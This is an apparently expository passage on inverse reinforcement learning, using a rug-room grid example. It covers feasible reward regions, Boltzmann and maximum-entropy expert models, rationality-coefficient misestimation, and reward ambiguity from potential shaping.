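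The reward functions that one demonstration rules out also depend on whether the learner compares it with single-action deviations or with complete alternative routes. Suppose the expert has a rug penalty of 5 and would step back after one step onto the rug. The single-action deviation from route A then takes eight steps and touches one rug cell. Preferring A to this deviation implies only ρ ≥ −2, while preferring A to the whole of route B implies ρ ≥ 1. The single-action method also requires knowing what the expert would do off the demonstrated route. Brown and Niekum study a teacher that already knows the policy, but a learner that has seen only one trajectory does not.

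Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) argue that people are unlikely to work through single-action deviations. Some of those deviations produce routes that no reward function in their example would favour, such as one that avoids the mud and later drives through it. A person is more likely to imagine the robot avoiding the mud both ways.

The two methods agree for a whole policy. By a standard result in dynamic programming, if no single-action deviation improves on the policy in any state, then deviating for longer doesn't improve on it either.

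### Redundant constraints, scaling and ties

Most of the inequalities don't change the region. If the rug room had another way round that took ten steps, comparing A with it would give −4w_step ≥ 0, the same half-plane as the comparison with C. A later demonstration can also make an earlier constraint redundant. Once the learner knows that 3w_step ≤ w_rug ≤ w_step, the step weight can't be positive, so the comparison with C rules out no further reward functions.

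Brown and Niekum remove redundant constraints with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. They rescale all the constraints to the same length, delete duplicates, and then test the rest one at a time. To test a constraint, they drop it and look for a point that violates it but satisfies all the others. If there is no such point, the constraint is redundant. In the six-cell grid, the agent can still move in five cells and has four actions in each, which gives twenty inequalities. Two of these define the whole region.

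Half-space constraints cannot determine the scale of the weights, however many there are. Every pair of routes has the same ranking under (−2.5, −1) as under (−250, −100), so the learner can infer only the ratio between the weights. (Scale does matter for an expert who sometimes errs, because larger differences in reward then make mistakes rarer.) Demonstrations also cannot rule out the all-zero reward function, at the tip of the cone, because it makes all routes equally good.

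A constant reward can cause the same problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks that never end, where a reward that is the same for every action in every state gives all policies the same total. It therefore remains feasible whatever the expert does. In the rug room, walks end at the goal and have different lengths, so a constant reward gives them different totals. The expert's choice of A rules out both a constant penalty for each step, which would make B the best route, and a constant bonus, which would make C the best.

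Ties also occur on the edges of the region, because the constraints use "at least as good as" rather than "better than". At ρ = 1, routes A and B both have a reward of −6. On the horizontal axis, where steps carry no penalty, A ties with C. Measured by the expert's true reward function, a learner that settled on ρ = 1 could lose 3 by breaking the tie in favour of B, and one that ignored steps could lose 2 by taking C. Brown and Niekum state that a learner loses nothing by planning with any non-constant reward function in the policy's class, but this does not always hold on the edges.

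### Measuring what is left

Because only the direction of the weights matters, researchers often fix their length. In the 2022 paper, Lee and colleagues require w to have length 1, which removes both the arbitrary scale and the all-zero reward. The possible values of w then form a circle if there are two weights, and the surface of a sphere if there are three. Before any demonstration, every point on the surface is possible, and each constraint rules out part of it. The smaller the remaining area, the more informative the demonstrations were. Larian and colleagues instead measure the volume of the region inside a ball of radius 1. Since the region is a cone, it takes up the same share of the ball's volume as of its surface area.

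The area also seems to be related to what people learn from demonstrations. In an online study by Lee and colleagues, 216 participants watched demonstrations and then predicted a robot's route in new environments. For each test, the researchers estimated how much the weights that would produce the correct route overlapped with the weights a participant might still consider possible. Participants gave the optimal route in 86% of the tests with high overlap, 71% of those with medium overlap and 40% of those with low overlap.

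However, the remaining reward functions can differ widely even when the feasible region is small. With the option of staying at the start, the region in the rug room covers only 1.2% of the sphere. Yet its edges include the reward function of an expert who cares only about reaching the goal and that of an expert who cares only about avoiding the rug, and these two directions are at right angles. It is therefore useful to also measure the region's diameter, the greatest distance between any two of its points, as Jeon and colleagues do. Here the diameter is about 1.41, out of a maximum of 2 on a sphere of radius 1.

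The area also depends on the units of the features. If each rug cell covers four square feet and the learner counts square feet instead of cells, the same demonstration of route A leaves 76 degrees instead of 45, even though the learner has the same evidence about ρ. Areas are therefore most useful for comparing demonstrations within one set of features, and a statement such as "one eighth of all directions" has little meaning unless the features are specified.

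Ties cause a more serious problem. Suppose the expert takes route A one day and route B the next, in the same room. If both choices were optimal, then w_rug ≤ w_step and w_rug ≥ w_step, so the weights must be equal. The region is then a line from the origin, with zero area. With only two weights, zero area is a fair description, since the learner has found that ρ = 1. If there were a third weight that neither choice constrained, the region would be a flat sheet with zero volume, even though the third weight could be anything.

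Brown and Niekum show that this causes errors in a method that Cakmak and Lopes proposed in 2012, which selects demonstrations by how much volume they remove. In one small grid, the method calculated that no uncertainty remained, even though the learner had no evidence about how two of the colours compared. Volume is also hard to compute with many features, and estimates from random points become unreliable. Brown and Niekum tested both methods on 20 random grids with eight features. Cakmak and Lopes's method took nearly three hours on average with ten million sampled points, and the resulting policy still chose a wrong action in 18.6% of states. Brown and Niekum's own method looks for demonstrations that supply every non-redundant constraint, without computing volume. It took about one second and had an error rate of 0.7%.

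### Other forms of reward function

The geometry requires the reward to be linear in the weights, but the features can be any function of the situation. For example, an expert who worries about leaving footprints might mind stepping on the rug at all but not care how many cells they cross. The right feature is then 1 for any route that touches the rug and 0 for other routes. The comparison of A with B implies that touching the rug is at least as bad for this expert as taking two steps. This fits the demonstration as well as a penalty per cell does, but the two can give different predictions for a wider rug. If crossing meant four rug cells and going round meant three extra steps, an expert with a penalty of at least 1 per cell would go round, while an expert with a single penalty of 2.5 for touching the rug would cross.

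The designer can avoid choosing features by giving every action in every state its own reward. The reward function is still linear, with one weight for each pair of state and action, so the feasible region is still a cone. Kim and colleagues describe this region using the expert's occupancy measure, the discounted share of time the expert spends on each pair. A reward function is feasible if no other achievable occupancy measure would score higher under it than the expert's. They fix the scale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1.

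Each demonstration reveals much less when every action in every cell can have its own reward. One of Kim and colleagues' test environments is a 20 by 20 grid with five actions, so it has 2,000 separate rewards. In the rug room, the choice of A over B would show only that the rewards along A add up to at least as much as those along B. The expert might dislike the rug, or might enjoy one particular cell by the window. Nothing connects the reward for one rug cell to the reward for another, so the learner could not apply what it had found to a rug in a different room. Some changes to such a reward function, known as potential shaping, do not affect the best behaviour.

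A neural network can generalize between similar states, but its reward is not linear in its parameters. Each rejected route still gives an inequality, R(τ_D) ≥ R(τ), but its boundary in parameter space can be curved, and the feasible region need not be a cone or even connected. The simple tests for redundancy and the measures of area therefore no longer apply. Kim and colleagues replace the constraints with penalties that grow with the violation, and check some constraints only on states that appear in the data. Training then produces one network that roughly satisfies the constraints but does not describe the other networks that would also do so.

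### Missing and neglected features

A missing feature can make correct demonstrations contradict one another. Suppose a dog sometimes sleeps beside route A, and the expert takes route C to avoid waking it. A learner that counts only rug cells and steps will infer that w_step ≥ 0, because the expert seems to have chosen a longer walk for its own sake. The next day the dog is outside and the expert takes route A, which implies w_step ≤ 0. The only reward functions left give steps a weight of zero and penalise the rug. The region has shrunk to a single line, and its lack of area makes the learner appear certain even though it is wrong. If someone then moves the furniture and the expert crosses the rug to avoid a ten-step detour, only the all-zero reward remains. If the expert makes no mistakes, the learner now has good reason to suspect a missing feature.

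With only the first demonstration, the learner would have had no such warning. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) points out that even methods that track uncertainty usually estimate which of their hypotheses is correct without checking whether any of them is. In the paper's example, a person pushes a robot's arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but none of the robot's features measures the distance to the table. The paper's method infers the rationality coefficient β together with the feature weights. If β is low for every possible set of weights, the person's behaviour looks close to random under all of them, and the robot can treat this as a sign that its features are inadequate.

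The warning is not reliable. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may explain the person's behaviour fairly well with the wrong features and mistake the remaining gap for slight noise. This becomes more likely as the set of possible reward functions grows, because a more flexible model can fit more behaviour. They see much more human input as the remedy, since a wrong model may explain each example separately but eventually fail to explain them all together.

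Even when the learner's list of features includes the right one, the expert may not have attended to it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who teaches a robot to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the robot's arm passes a laptop at varying distances. Suppose two demonstrations differ only in that distance, which is 10 cm in one and 30 cm in the other. A learner that treats both as optimal has to give distance a weight of zero. But the person may care about the laptop and have found it hard to control everything at once.

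The demonstrations alone don't show which explanation is right, so Merker and colleagues' method has the robot request more. The method looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations. It uses simulated trajectories to estimate how much variation to expect when someone is or isn't trying to control a feature. The robot then tells the person which feature is uncertain and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. In a simulation and a user study with a real robot arm, the method recovered the reward function significantly better with these targeted requests than with random ones.

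## Evidence from an expert who sometimes errs

Half-space constraints assume that the expert never makes mistakes. Suppose the expert takes route A on nine days but, distracted on the tenth, walks straight across the rug. If all ten choices were optimal, ρ would have to be exactly 1, so one mistake would outweigh nine good demonstrations. Most methods therefore replace the constraints with a probability model, in which an expert is more likely to take a route the better it scores under the expert's reward function.

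### From a constraint to a probability

The inequalities that Jeon and colleagues use are the limiting case of a Boltzmann-rational expert who never errs. For an expert who does err, the probability of demonstrating τ_D is

P(τ_D | R) = exp(β R(τ_D)) / Σ exp(β R(τ)),

where exp(x) means e to the power x, and the sum runs over every trajectory τ in the choice set, including τ_D itself. Only differences in reward matter, because adding the same amount to every reward multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor. At β = 1, the expert takes a route that is one step worse about 37% as often as the better one.

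For an expert with ρ = 2.5, the rewards of A, B and C are −6, −9 and −8. At β = 1, if A has a weight of 1, then B has a weight of exp(−3), or 0.05, and C has a weight of exp(−2), or 0.14. The chance of A is 1 divided by the total of 1.19, which is 0.84. The same calculation for other values of ρ gives this table:

| ρ | Reward of A minus reward of B | Chance of A at β = 1 | Chance of A at β = 5 |
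|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.000000002 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.26 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.993 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 0.84 | 0.99995 |
| 50 | 98 | 0.88 | 0.99995 |

The learner combines these chances with what it believed beforehand, using Bayes' rule:

P(R | τ_D) ∝ P(τ_D | R) × P(R).

Here P(R) is the prior, the probability the learner gave to R before the demonstration, and the result is the posterior. At β = 1, the expert takes route A with probability 0.84 if ρ = 2.5 and 0.26 if ρ = 0.5, so seeing route A favours ρ = 2.5 by 3.25 to 1. At β = 5, it favours ρ = 2.5 by about 149 to 1, because a reliable expert who didn't much mind the rug would almost never go round it. If the learner starts out thinking ρ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 5, it gives a 20% chance to values below 1. After the demonstration, that chance falls to about 8% at β = 1 and about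 2% at β = 5.

The demonstration no longer excludes any reward function. Even an expert who enjoys the rug, with ρ = −1, would take route A about one time in fifty at β = 1. Values of ρ above 1, which fit equally well under the hard constraint, now fit to different degrees. The demonstration is more likely when A beats B by a larger margin, so ρ = 2.5 fits somewhat better than ρ = 1.5. This difference shrinks as β rises, since an expert with β = 5 would almost certainly take A at either value of ρ.

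The demonstration still sets no upper limit on ρ. As ρ rises, the chance of A levels off at 0.88, its value in a choice between A and C alone. A penalty of 50 therefore explains the demonstration slightly better than the true penalty does. If the learner had a prior spread evenly over all positive values of ρ, the posterior would not add up to a finite total. Any upper limit has to come from the prior or from another demonstration.

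The slip on the tenth day can provide one. If the demonstrations are independent, the learner multiplies their probabilities. For nine walks along A and one along B, the most likely ρ at β = 1 is about 2.0, the penalty at which the expert would cross the rug one day in ten. An expert with ρ = 2.5 would cross about one day in 24. Mistakes are informative because those that lose more reward should be rarer.

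Larger weights have the same effect as a larger β, so the learner can infer only the product of the two. For example, an expert with weights (−2.5, −1) and β = 2 behaves exactly like one with weights (−5, −2) and β = 1.

### Settling for good enough

Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form with an idea from the economist Herbert Simon, who proposed that people satisfice, meaning they accept a good enough option instead of searching for the best. They model such a person as someone whose average reward falls short of the maximum by some amount ε.

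Knowing ε doesn't determine how the expert chooses. An expert with ρ = 2.5 who loses 0.35 on an average walk might take A 88% of the time and B otherwise, or A 82% of the time and C otherwise, or some mixture of all three. To choose among these possibilities without further assumptions, Jeon and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes set out in 1957. It selects the distribution p with the highest entropy, −Σ p log p, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread.

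The calculation maximises this entropy under two conditions: the probabilities add up to 1, and the average reward equals the maximum minus ε. Using a Lagrange multiplier for each condition and setting the derivative to zero gives

log p(τ) = β R(τ) + constant,

which is the Boltzmann formula once we take exponentials. The rationality coefficient β is the multiplier on the reward condition, and it takes whatever value produces the shortfall ε. For the expert who loses 0.35, β is 1, and the chances of A, B and C are 84%, 4% and 11%. As ε shrinks to zero, β grows without limit. An expert who picks among the three routes at random loses 1.67 on average, which corresponds to β = 0. A larger loss requires a negative β and describes someone who tends to pick bad routes.

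The derivation shows what to assume about someone when we know only their average loss, but it isn't evidence that people err in this way. Learners also usually fix β rather than ε, and the two aren't interchangeable when the reward is unknown. At β = 1, an expert with ρ = 2.5 loses 0.35 per walk and one with ρ = 1 loses 0.13, so the same β corresponds to different amounts of error under different reward functions.

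### Choosing one action at a time

An expert may make many small decisions along the way instead of choosing a complete route at the start. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the exponential formula to each action. They use Q*(s, a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The probability of the action is

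P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, b)),

with the sum running over all the actions b available in s. (They write α for β.) They assume that the expert is trying to maximise the total reward, not exploring, and follows a policy that doesn't change over time. The probability of a whole record is then the product of the probabilities of its actions. The learner doesn't need complete trajectories or an infallible expert, and it can combine evidence from several experts.

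Ramachandran and Amir's method keeps a probability distribution over reward functions, and the designer can use the prior to encode what they know about the task. A uniform prior suits a designer who knows nothing. If most states probably have negligible rewards, a prior concentrated around zero is more suitable. For a planning task with a goal, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior with two peaks, one at low rewards for ordinary states and one at high rewards for the goal.

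The posterior rarely has a usable formula, but an algorithm called PolicyWalk can draw samples from it. PolicyWalk places a grid over the space of reward functions, starts at a random point on the grid, and computes the optimal policy there. At each step it proposes a neighbouring reward function. If the current policy is not optimal for the proposed function, the algorithm updates the policy, which usually takes only a few rounds of planning because the two reward functions are similar. It always moves if the proposed function is more probable than the current one. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the proposed function's probability divided by the current one's. Over a long walk, the share of time spent near each reward function approximates its posterior probability.

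Ramachandran and Amir prove that with N states and a uniform prior, the number of steps the walk needs grows roughly as N², provided that the largest possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N. They argue that this condition is no real restriction, because multiplying all rewards by a constant doesn't change the best policy. But if β stays fixed, shrinking the rewards makes the expert less reliable, and an expert with tiny rewards acts almost at random. The theorem therefore covers cases in which the demonstrations contain little evidence.

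Ramachandran and Amir tested their method, PolicyWalk, on random decision problems with between 10 and 1,000 states. One simulated expert had learned by trial and error but stopped before reaching the optimal policy, and the other looked ahead slightly less far than the task required. PolicyWalk came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less reward. The comparison somewhat favours PolicyWalk, because Ng and Russell's algorithm assumes an optimal expert and neither expert was optimal. In a further test on simulated adventure games, a prior that linked the rewards of similar states did significantly better than uninformed priors.

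### Choosing a whole trajectory

A year later, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2008) went back to whole trajectories, starting from feature counts. If the reward is linear in the features, a learner whose average feature counts match the expert's earns the same average reward, whatever the true weights are. But when the expert sometimes errs, many distributions over trajectories have matching counts. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, which favors some trajectories over others only as far as the counts require.

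When actions have predictable outcomes, the result is again the Boltzmann formula, with β absorbed into the weights. Finding the matching distribution is also the same problem as finding the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The learner starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts each weight in proportion to

(the expert's average count) − (the count the model expects).

When the expert demonstrates A, the expert's rug count is 0, while the model's expected count at ρ = 2.5 is 0.08 rug cells per walk. The learner therefore raises the rug penalty ρ, which lowers the expected count. No finite penalty brings that count to exactly 0, so with this demonstration alone ρ would keep growing. To prevent this, the learner can penalise large weights, which has the same effect as a prior.

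The trajectory-level and action-level models also assign different probabilities to branching routes. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good paths between two points, two of which share their first stretch of road. Their trajectory-level model gives each path a probability of one third. In the action-level model, the traveller first chooses between two equally good roads with equal probability, so the separate path gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. On the return trip the probabilities would differ, because the paths branch in other places. The action-level model can also give the route with the highest reward a lower probability than a worse one.

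In the rug room, the two models agree if all three routes separate at the first step. If A and C start in the same direction and separate later, the action-level model raises the odds in favour of ρ = 2.5 from 3.25 to 3.5. The effect is small, but it comes from where the routes separate, not from anything the expert values.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the approaches using more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Their map had over 300,000 road segments, and 22 features described the types of road and turn on each trip. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

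| Method | Average share of the route's distance predicted | Trips with at least 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning, which looks for one reward function that clearly favours the demonstrations | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-level model | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Trajectory-level model | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The trajectory-level model was significantly better than the others, though only slightly better than the action-level model. The difference was clearer in the probabilities the two models gave to the routes drivers took, which were nearly three times as high under the trajectory-level model, on a geometric average.

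### When outcomes depend on chance

The trajectory-level model suits road maps because a driver who turns left ends up on the left-hand road. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that nobody can choose a trajectory in advance when outcomes are random. For this case, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that multiplies the exponential of each trajectory's reward by the probability of its random outcomes, assuming that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

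A simple bet shows what can happen when randomness has a large effect. Suppose the expert can take a certain reward of 1 or toss a fair coin to win 4 or lose 4. The formula gives the certain option a weight of exp(1), or 2.7, and the coin toss a weight of half of exp(4) plus half of exp(−4), or 27.3. It predicts that the expert will gamble 91% of the time, although the gamble is worth 0 on average. The action-level model compares the average rewards, 0 and 1, and predicts a gamble 27% of the time.

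The trajectory-level formula goes wrong because it treats winning as something the expert can choose. The winning trajectory has a very high reward, and the exponential makes it dominate the total. The formula therefore assigns too low a probability to the expert taking the certain reward. If the expert does take it, the inference wrongly shifts towards reward functions in which the prize is worth less.

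Ziebart and colleagues started with a more exact formula before approximating it. The exact formula works out the choice separately for each possible result of the coin and then averages. It predicts a gamble 48% of the time, which is closer, but it describes an expert who knows how the coin will land before deciding.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, repaired the problem. They maximise the uncertainty of each action given only the states the expert has already seen, so that future outcomes can't influence earlier choices. With β = 1 and no discounting, the solution works backwards from the end of the task using two equations:

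Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + the average of V_soft over the possible next states

V_soft(s) = log Σ exp(Q_soft(s, a)), summed over the actions a.

The probability of an action is exp(Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)). The model takes an ordinary average over chance outcomes, so it predicts that the expert gambles 27% of the time, as the action-level model does. It differs from Ramachandran and Amir's formula because V_soft counts every way of continuing, not only the best. On the forked road, two equally good continuations are worth log 2, or 0.69, more than one. The shared road is therefore twice as likely as the separate path, and each of the three paths again has a probability of one third. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the 2008 model as the special case in which transitions are deterministic.

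In one test, Ziebart and colleagues added noise to the controls of a simulated helicopter in a hovering task and used five of the resulting flights as demonstrations. Maximum margin planning performed poorly because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. The causal-entropy method learned a cost function whose best controller flew at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better. The 2026 textbook by Gammelli and colleagues still uses the older treatment of chance, teaching maximum entropy IRL with a trajectory distribution that includes the random transitions.

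### Adding up the alternatives

In the rug example, all the evidence about ρ comes from the bottom of the Boltzmann fraction. The reward of A is −6 whatever ρ is, so the top never changes, and a learner that ignored the sum over alternatives would find out nothing about the rug. (Ramachandran and Amir's proof about PolicyWalk treats this sum as a constant, which is a further reason for caution about it.)

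Three routes are easy to add up, but a floor with four possible moves at each step has about a trillion different walks of 20 steps. For problems with a manageable number of states, Ziebart and colleagues give an algorithm that avoids listing them. It starts at the end and stores, for each state, the total weight of all the ways of finishing from there. It calculates the total for an earlier state from the totals of its neighbours. On a 20 by 20 grid, this takes about 32,000 small calculations. A second pass, running forwards, gives the expected number of visits to each state and hence the feature counts.

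A robot arm moves through a continuous space, which has too many states for this calculation. Jeon and colleagues list several approximations. One replaces the reward near the demonstration with a quadratic function, for which the total has a formula. Another samples trajectories and corrects for how likely each one was to be picked. If the sample missed route B, the effect would be the same as leaving it out of the choice set, and the learner would find out nothing about ρ.

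Action-level models have a shorter sum, with one term for each available action, but every term requires a Q* value, and finding those values means planning the rest of the task. PolicyWalk may have to do this thousands of times. The ValueWalk method, from *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024), reverses the calculation by sampling Q-values and then working out the rewards that would produce them. This takes much less computation, because the reward of an action is its Q-value minus the discounted average value of the best action in the next state.

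Sampling is still slow for large problems. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses variational inference, which picks a convenient family of distributions and searches for the member closest to the posterior. The paper's method, QVIRL, models the Q-values as jointly normal, and a neural network determines their means, standard deviations and correlations. Averaging the Boltzmann formula over this distribution has no exact solution, so QVIRL uses an approximation that moves the action probabilities closer together when the Q-values are uncertain. It also approximates the value of the best next action, because the maximum of several normal variables isn't normal.

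On 100 random 8 by 8 grids with five short demonstrations each, QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states, compared with 89% for ValueWalk and 52% for AVRIL, an earlier variational method that keeps only a single estimate of the Q-values. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one 100, QVIRL's policies scored 71, slightly below ValueWalk's 75. QVIRL is the first Bayesian method for IRL to learn from raw pixels. With 20 demonstrations of each of two Atari games, it scored 19.7 at Pong and 701 at Space Invaders, while a leading imitation method that gives no measure of uncertainty scored 20.0 and 740.

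### Near-duplicate routes

Even an exact sum can mislead, because it depends on how many similar alternatives there are. Suppose the room has ten more routes that are almost the same as C, each taking eight steps and avoiding the rug. At β = 1, an expert with ρ = 2.5 now has a 39% chance of taking A, since the eleven eight-step routes together have a 59% chance. The ratio of the demonstration's support for 2.5 over 0.5 falls from 3.25 to about 2.1. If the ten extra routes are near-copies of B instead, the ratio rises to about 18. These changes come entirely from adding near-copies, since the expert takes A in every case.

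*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) argues that this problem is inherent in applying the Boltzmann model to movement. The model comes from theories of choice between a few distinct options, and economists noticed the trouble with duplicates as early as 1960. Physical trajectories form a continuum in which every path has countless near-copies, and some regions are more crowded than others. A Boltzmann learner therefore draws too weak a conclusion from an expert's path in a crowded region, and too strong a conclusion from an unusual path, such as one that squeezes between two obstacles.

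Their alternative, called LESS, divides each trajectory's weight by the crowding around it:

P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)) / Σ s(τ, τ′),

where s(τ, τ′) measures how similar the features of τ and τ′ are, and falls towards zero as they become more different. If the eleven versions of C have identical features and the other routes are clearly different, each version gets one eleventh of its former weight. Together they count as one route, and the support for 2.5 returns to 3.25 to 1.

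To test whether the Boltzmann model or LESS describes people better, Bobu and colleagues asked online participants to choose a path around an obstacle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw the same two paths plus two more on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that the share going left would fall to 23%, and LESS predicted that it would stay at 47.5%. The observed share, 41%, differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. However, only 37 people saw all four paths, and the true share may well lie between the two predictions.

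The two models also differed in how much their results depended on sampling. Twelve people guided a robot arm through household tasks, and the researchers repeated the inference with different random samples of alternative trajectories. When the arm had to keep a coffee mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent results than the other model with samples of up to 100 trajectories. With 300 or more, the difference was not significant.

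LESS needs a good measure of similarity, which may depend on features that don't affect the reward. For example, people may group paths by which side of the obstacle they pass, even if they don't care which side. In simulations that hid such features from the learner, LESS still did better than the Boltzmann model when the demonstrations followed LESS. When the simulated expert followed the Boltzmann model instead, Boltzmann inference was better.

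### When the learner misjudges β

Many researchers set β to 1 or another convenient number, but the choice can affect the conclusions as much as the demonstration does. Suppose the expert with ρ = 2.5 errs, and the learner sees only this one walk across the rug. The walk favours ρ = 0.5 over ρ = 2.5 by about 17 to 1 at β = 1, and by more than three million to 1 at β = 5. A learner with strong prior reasons to believe that ρ = 2.5 could reasonably keep that belief at β = 1, but not at β = 5.

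Ghosal and colleagues prove that, in general, when an expert makes a suboptimal choice, the probability of that choice under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In their simulations on small grids, overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it, so they advise choosing a low value when in doubt. They also argue that a low value is safe when the expert is perfect, because the true reward function then has the highest likelihood for any β. The rug example contradicts the claim about likelihood. Route A is optimal at ρ = 2.5, but when β = 1, a penalty of 50 makes that route more likely than a penalty of 2.5 does.

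More data doesn't correct a wrong assumption about β. Suppose the expert has β = 1 and ρ = 2.5, and so crosses the rug on 4% of walks. After a very large number of walks, a learner that assumes β = 5 will settle on a ρ of about 1.3, because an expert that reliable would cross that often only if B were nearly as good as A. A learner that assumes β = 0.5 will settle on about 3.8. Both learners go round the rug in the original room. But if going round took four extra steps, the first learner would cross, which earns 1 less than going round under the expert's reward function. If it took six, the second learner would go round, which earns 1 less than crossing.

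The learner can instead estimate β from data. Ghosal and colleagues first gave each person a known reward function and asked for feedback that followed it, then chose the β that made this feedback most likely. In simulations, a learner with 20 such responses did about as well as one that knew the true β. Fitting β also helped when the simulated people had systematic biases, though *Human irrationality* (2021) found that a learner does much better with a correct model of the bias.

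*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the learner can't identify β without a known reward, because β and the scale of the reward always appear as a product. The rug example avoids this problem by fixing the penalty for each step at 1. Route C is two steps longer than route A and crosses the same amount of rug, so the expert takes C exp(−2β) times as often as A, whatever ρ is. If the learner sees one walk along C for every seven or so along A, then β is about 1.

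## What stays ambiguous when the expert's whole policy is known

So far the learner has seen only a few walks, guessed at the choice set or misjudged β. Suppose now that it has none of these problems. It knows how every action changes the state, how the expert discounts the future, and what the expert does in every cell of the floor, including cells that no demonstration visits. Even then, it can't work out the whole reward function. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces this problem back to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function.

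### When a policy is optimal

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes every reward function that makes a known policy optimal. Take a reward R(s) that depends only on the state, and let V(s) be the total discounted reward that the policy π collects from s onwards. Any action in s earns the same R(s) immediately, so a different action can be better only if it leads to better states on average. The policy is therefore optimal exactly when

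Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state s and action a,

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and each sum runs over the possible next states s′. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives this from Bellman's condition for optimality.

V depends on R, but only linearly. If P_π is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, then V = R + γP_πV, so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R. Writing P_a for the transition matrix when the agent always takes action a, the condition becomes

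(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The learner knows everything here except the reward function R, so each constraint restricts R to a half-space. The constraints on the reward weights have the same form, but here there is one unknown for each state instead of one for each feature.

The all-zero reward function always satisfies these inequalities, because V is then zero everywhere and so are both sides of each inequality. In a task that never ends, any constant reward also satisfies them. If the reward in such a task can also depend on the action, another solution is a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what the expert would do and 0 otherwise. Cao and colleagues mention a reward of this kind. Maximising it reproduces the expert's behaviour perfectly without revealing why the expert behaves that way.

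### Potential shaping

Some of the other solutions look far more informative than these and are just as wrong. Assign a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state. Potential shaping adds the potential of the state the agent enters and subtracts that of the state it leaves:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the rug room γ is 1. Give the start a potential of 0 and the goal a potential of 6. The cells in between can have any potential, so let both rug cells on route B have 10 and the plain cell after them have 0. For the expert with ρ = 2.5, route B then looks like this:

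| Move on route B | Original reward | Change in potential | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start onto the rug | −3.5 | +10 | 6.5 |
| To the second rug cell | −3.5 | 0 | −3.5 |
| Off the rug | −1 | −10 | −11 |
| To the goal | −1 | +6 | 5 |
| Total | −9 | +6 | −3 |

Every potential along the way is added once and subtracted once, so the change in a route's total reward depends only on where the route starts and ends. Routes A and C also gain 6, which takes them from −6 to 0 and from −8 to −2. The ranking of the routes and the gaps between them stay the same. Yet the shaped reward function gives a reward of 6.5 for stepping onto a rug that the expert dislikes.

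With discounting, a nonzero potential at the goal changes a route's return by an amount that depends on the route's length. At γ = 0.9, a goal potential of 6 would add 3.9 to a four-step route but only 2.6 to an eight-step one, which favours short routes. The usual definition avoids this by fixing the potential at zero wherever a task ends. A start potential of −6 then adds 6 to every route at any discount factor.

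Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, it is the only change guaranteed to do this without further assumptions about the environment. A learner that allows rewards of this form will therefore never rule out a shaped version of the true reward, no matter how many environments it watches perfect experts in.

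This problem didn't arise in the rug example because the learner's two features ruled out shaped rewards. If shaping added x for each rug cell and y for each step, all three routes would have to gain the same amount, so 6y = 2x + 4y = 8y, which is possible only if x and y are both zero. The designer's choice of features, not the demonstrations, removed the ambiguity. Adding a third feature for reaching the goal brings some of the ambiguity back, because changing that feature's weight is the same as changing the goal's potential.

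### The feasible set of a perfect expert

*Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) defines the feasible reward set as all the reward functions that make the expert's policy optimal. This set is the feasible reward region described earlier, in the case where the evidence is a complete policy.

To construct any member of this set, we choose a value V(s) for each state s and a margin of zero or more for each action the expert doesn't take there. The reward for the expert's action in s is V(s) minus the discounted average value of the next state. The reward for any other action is the same quantity, calculated for that action, minus its margin. The expert's actions then achieve the chosen values, and no other action does better.

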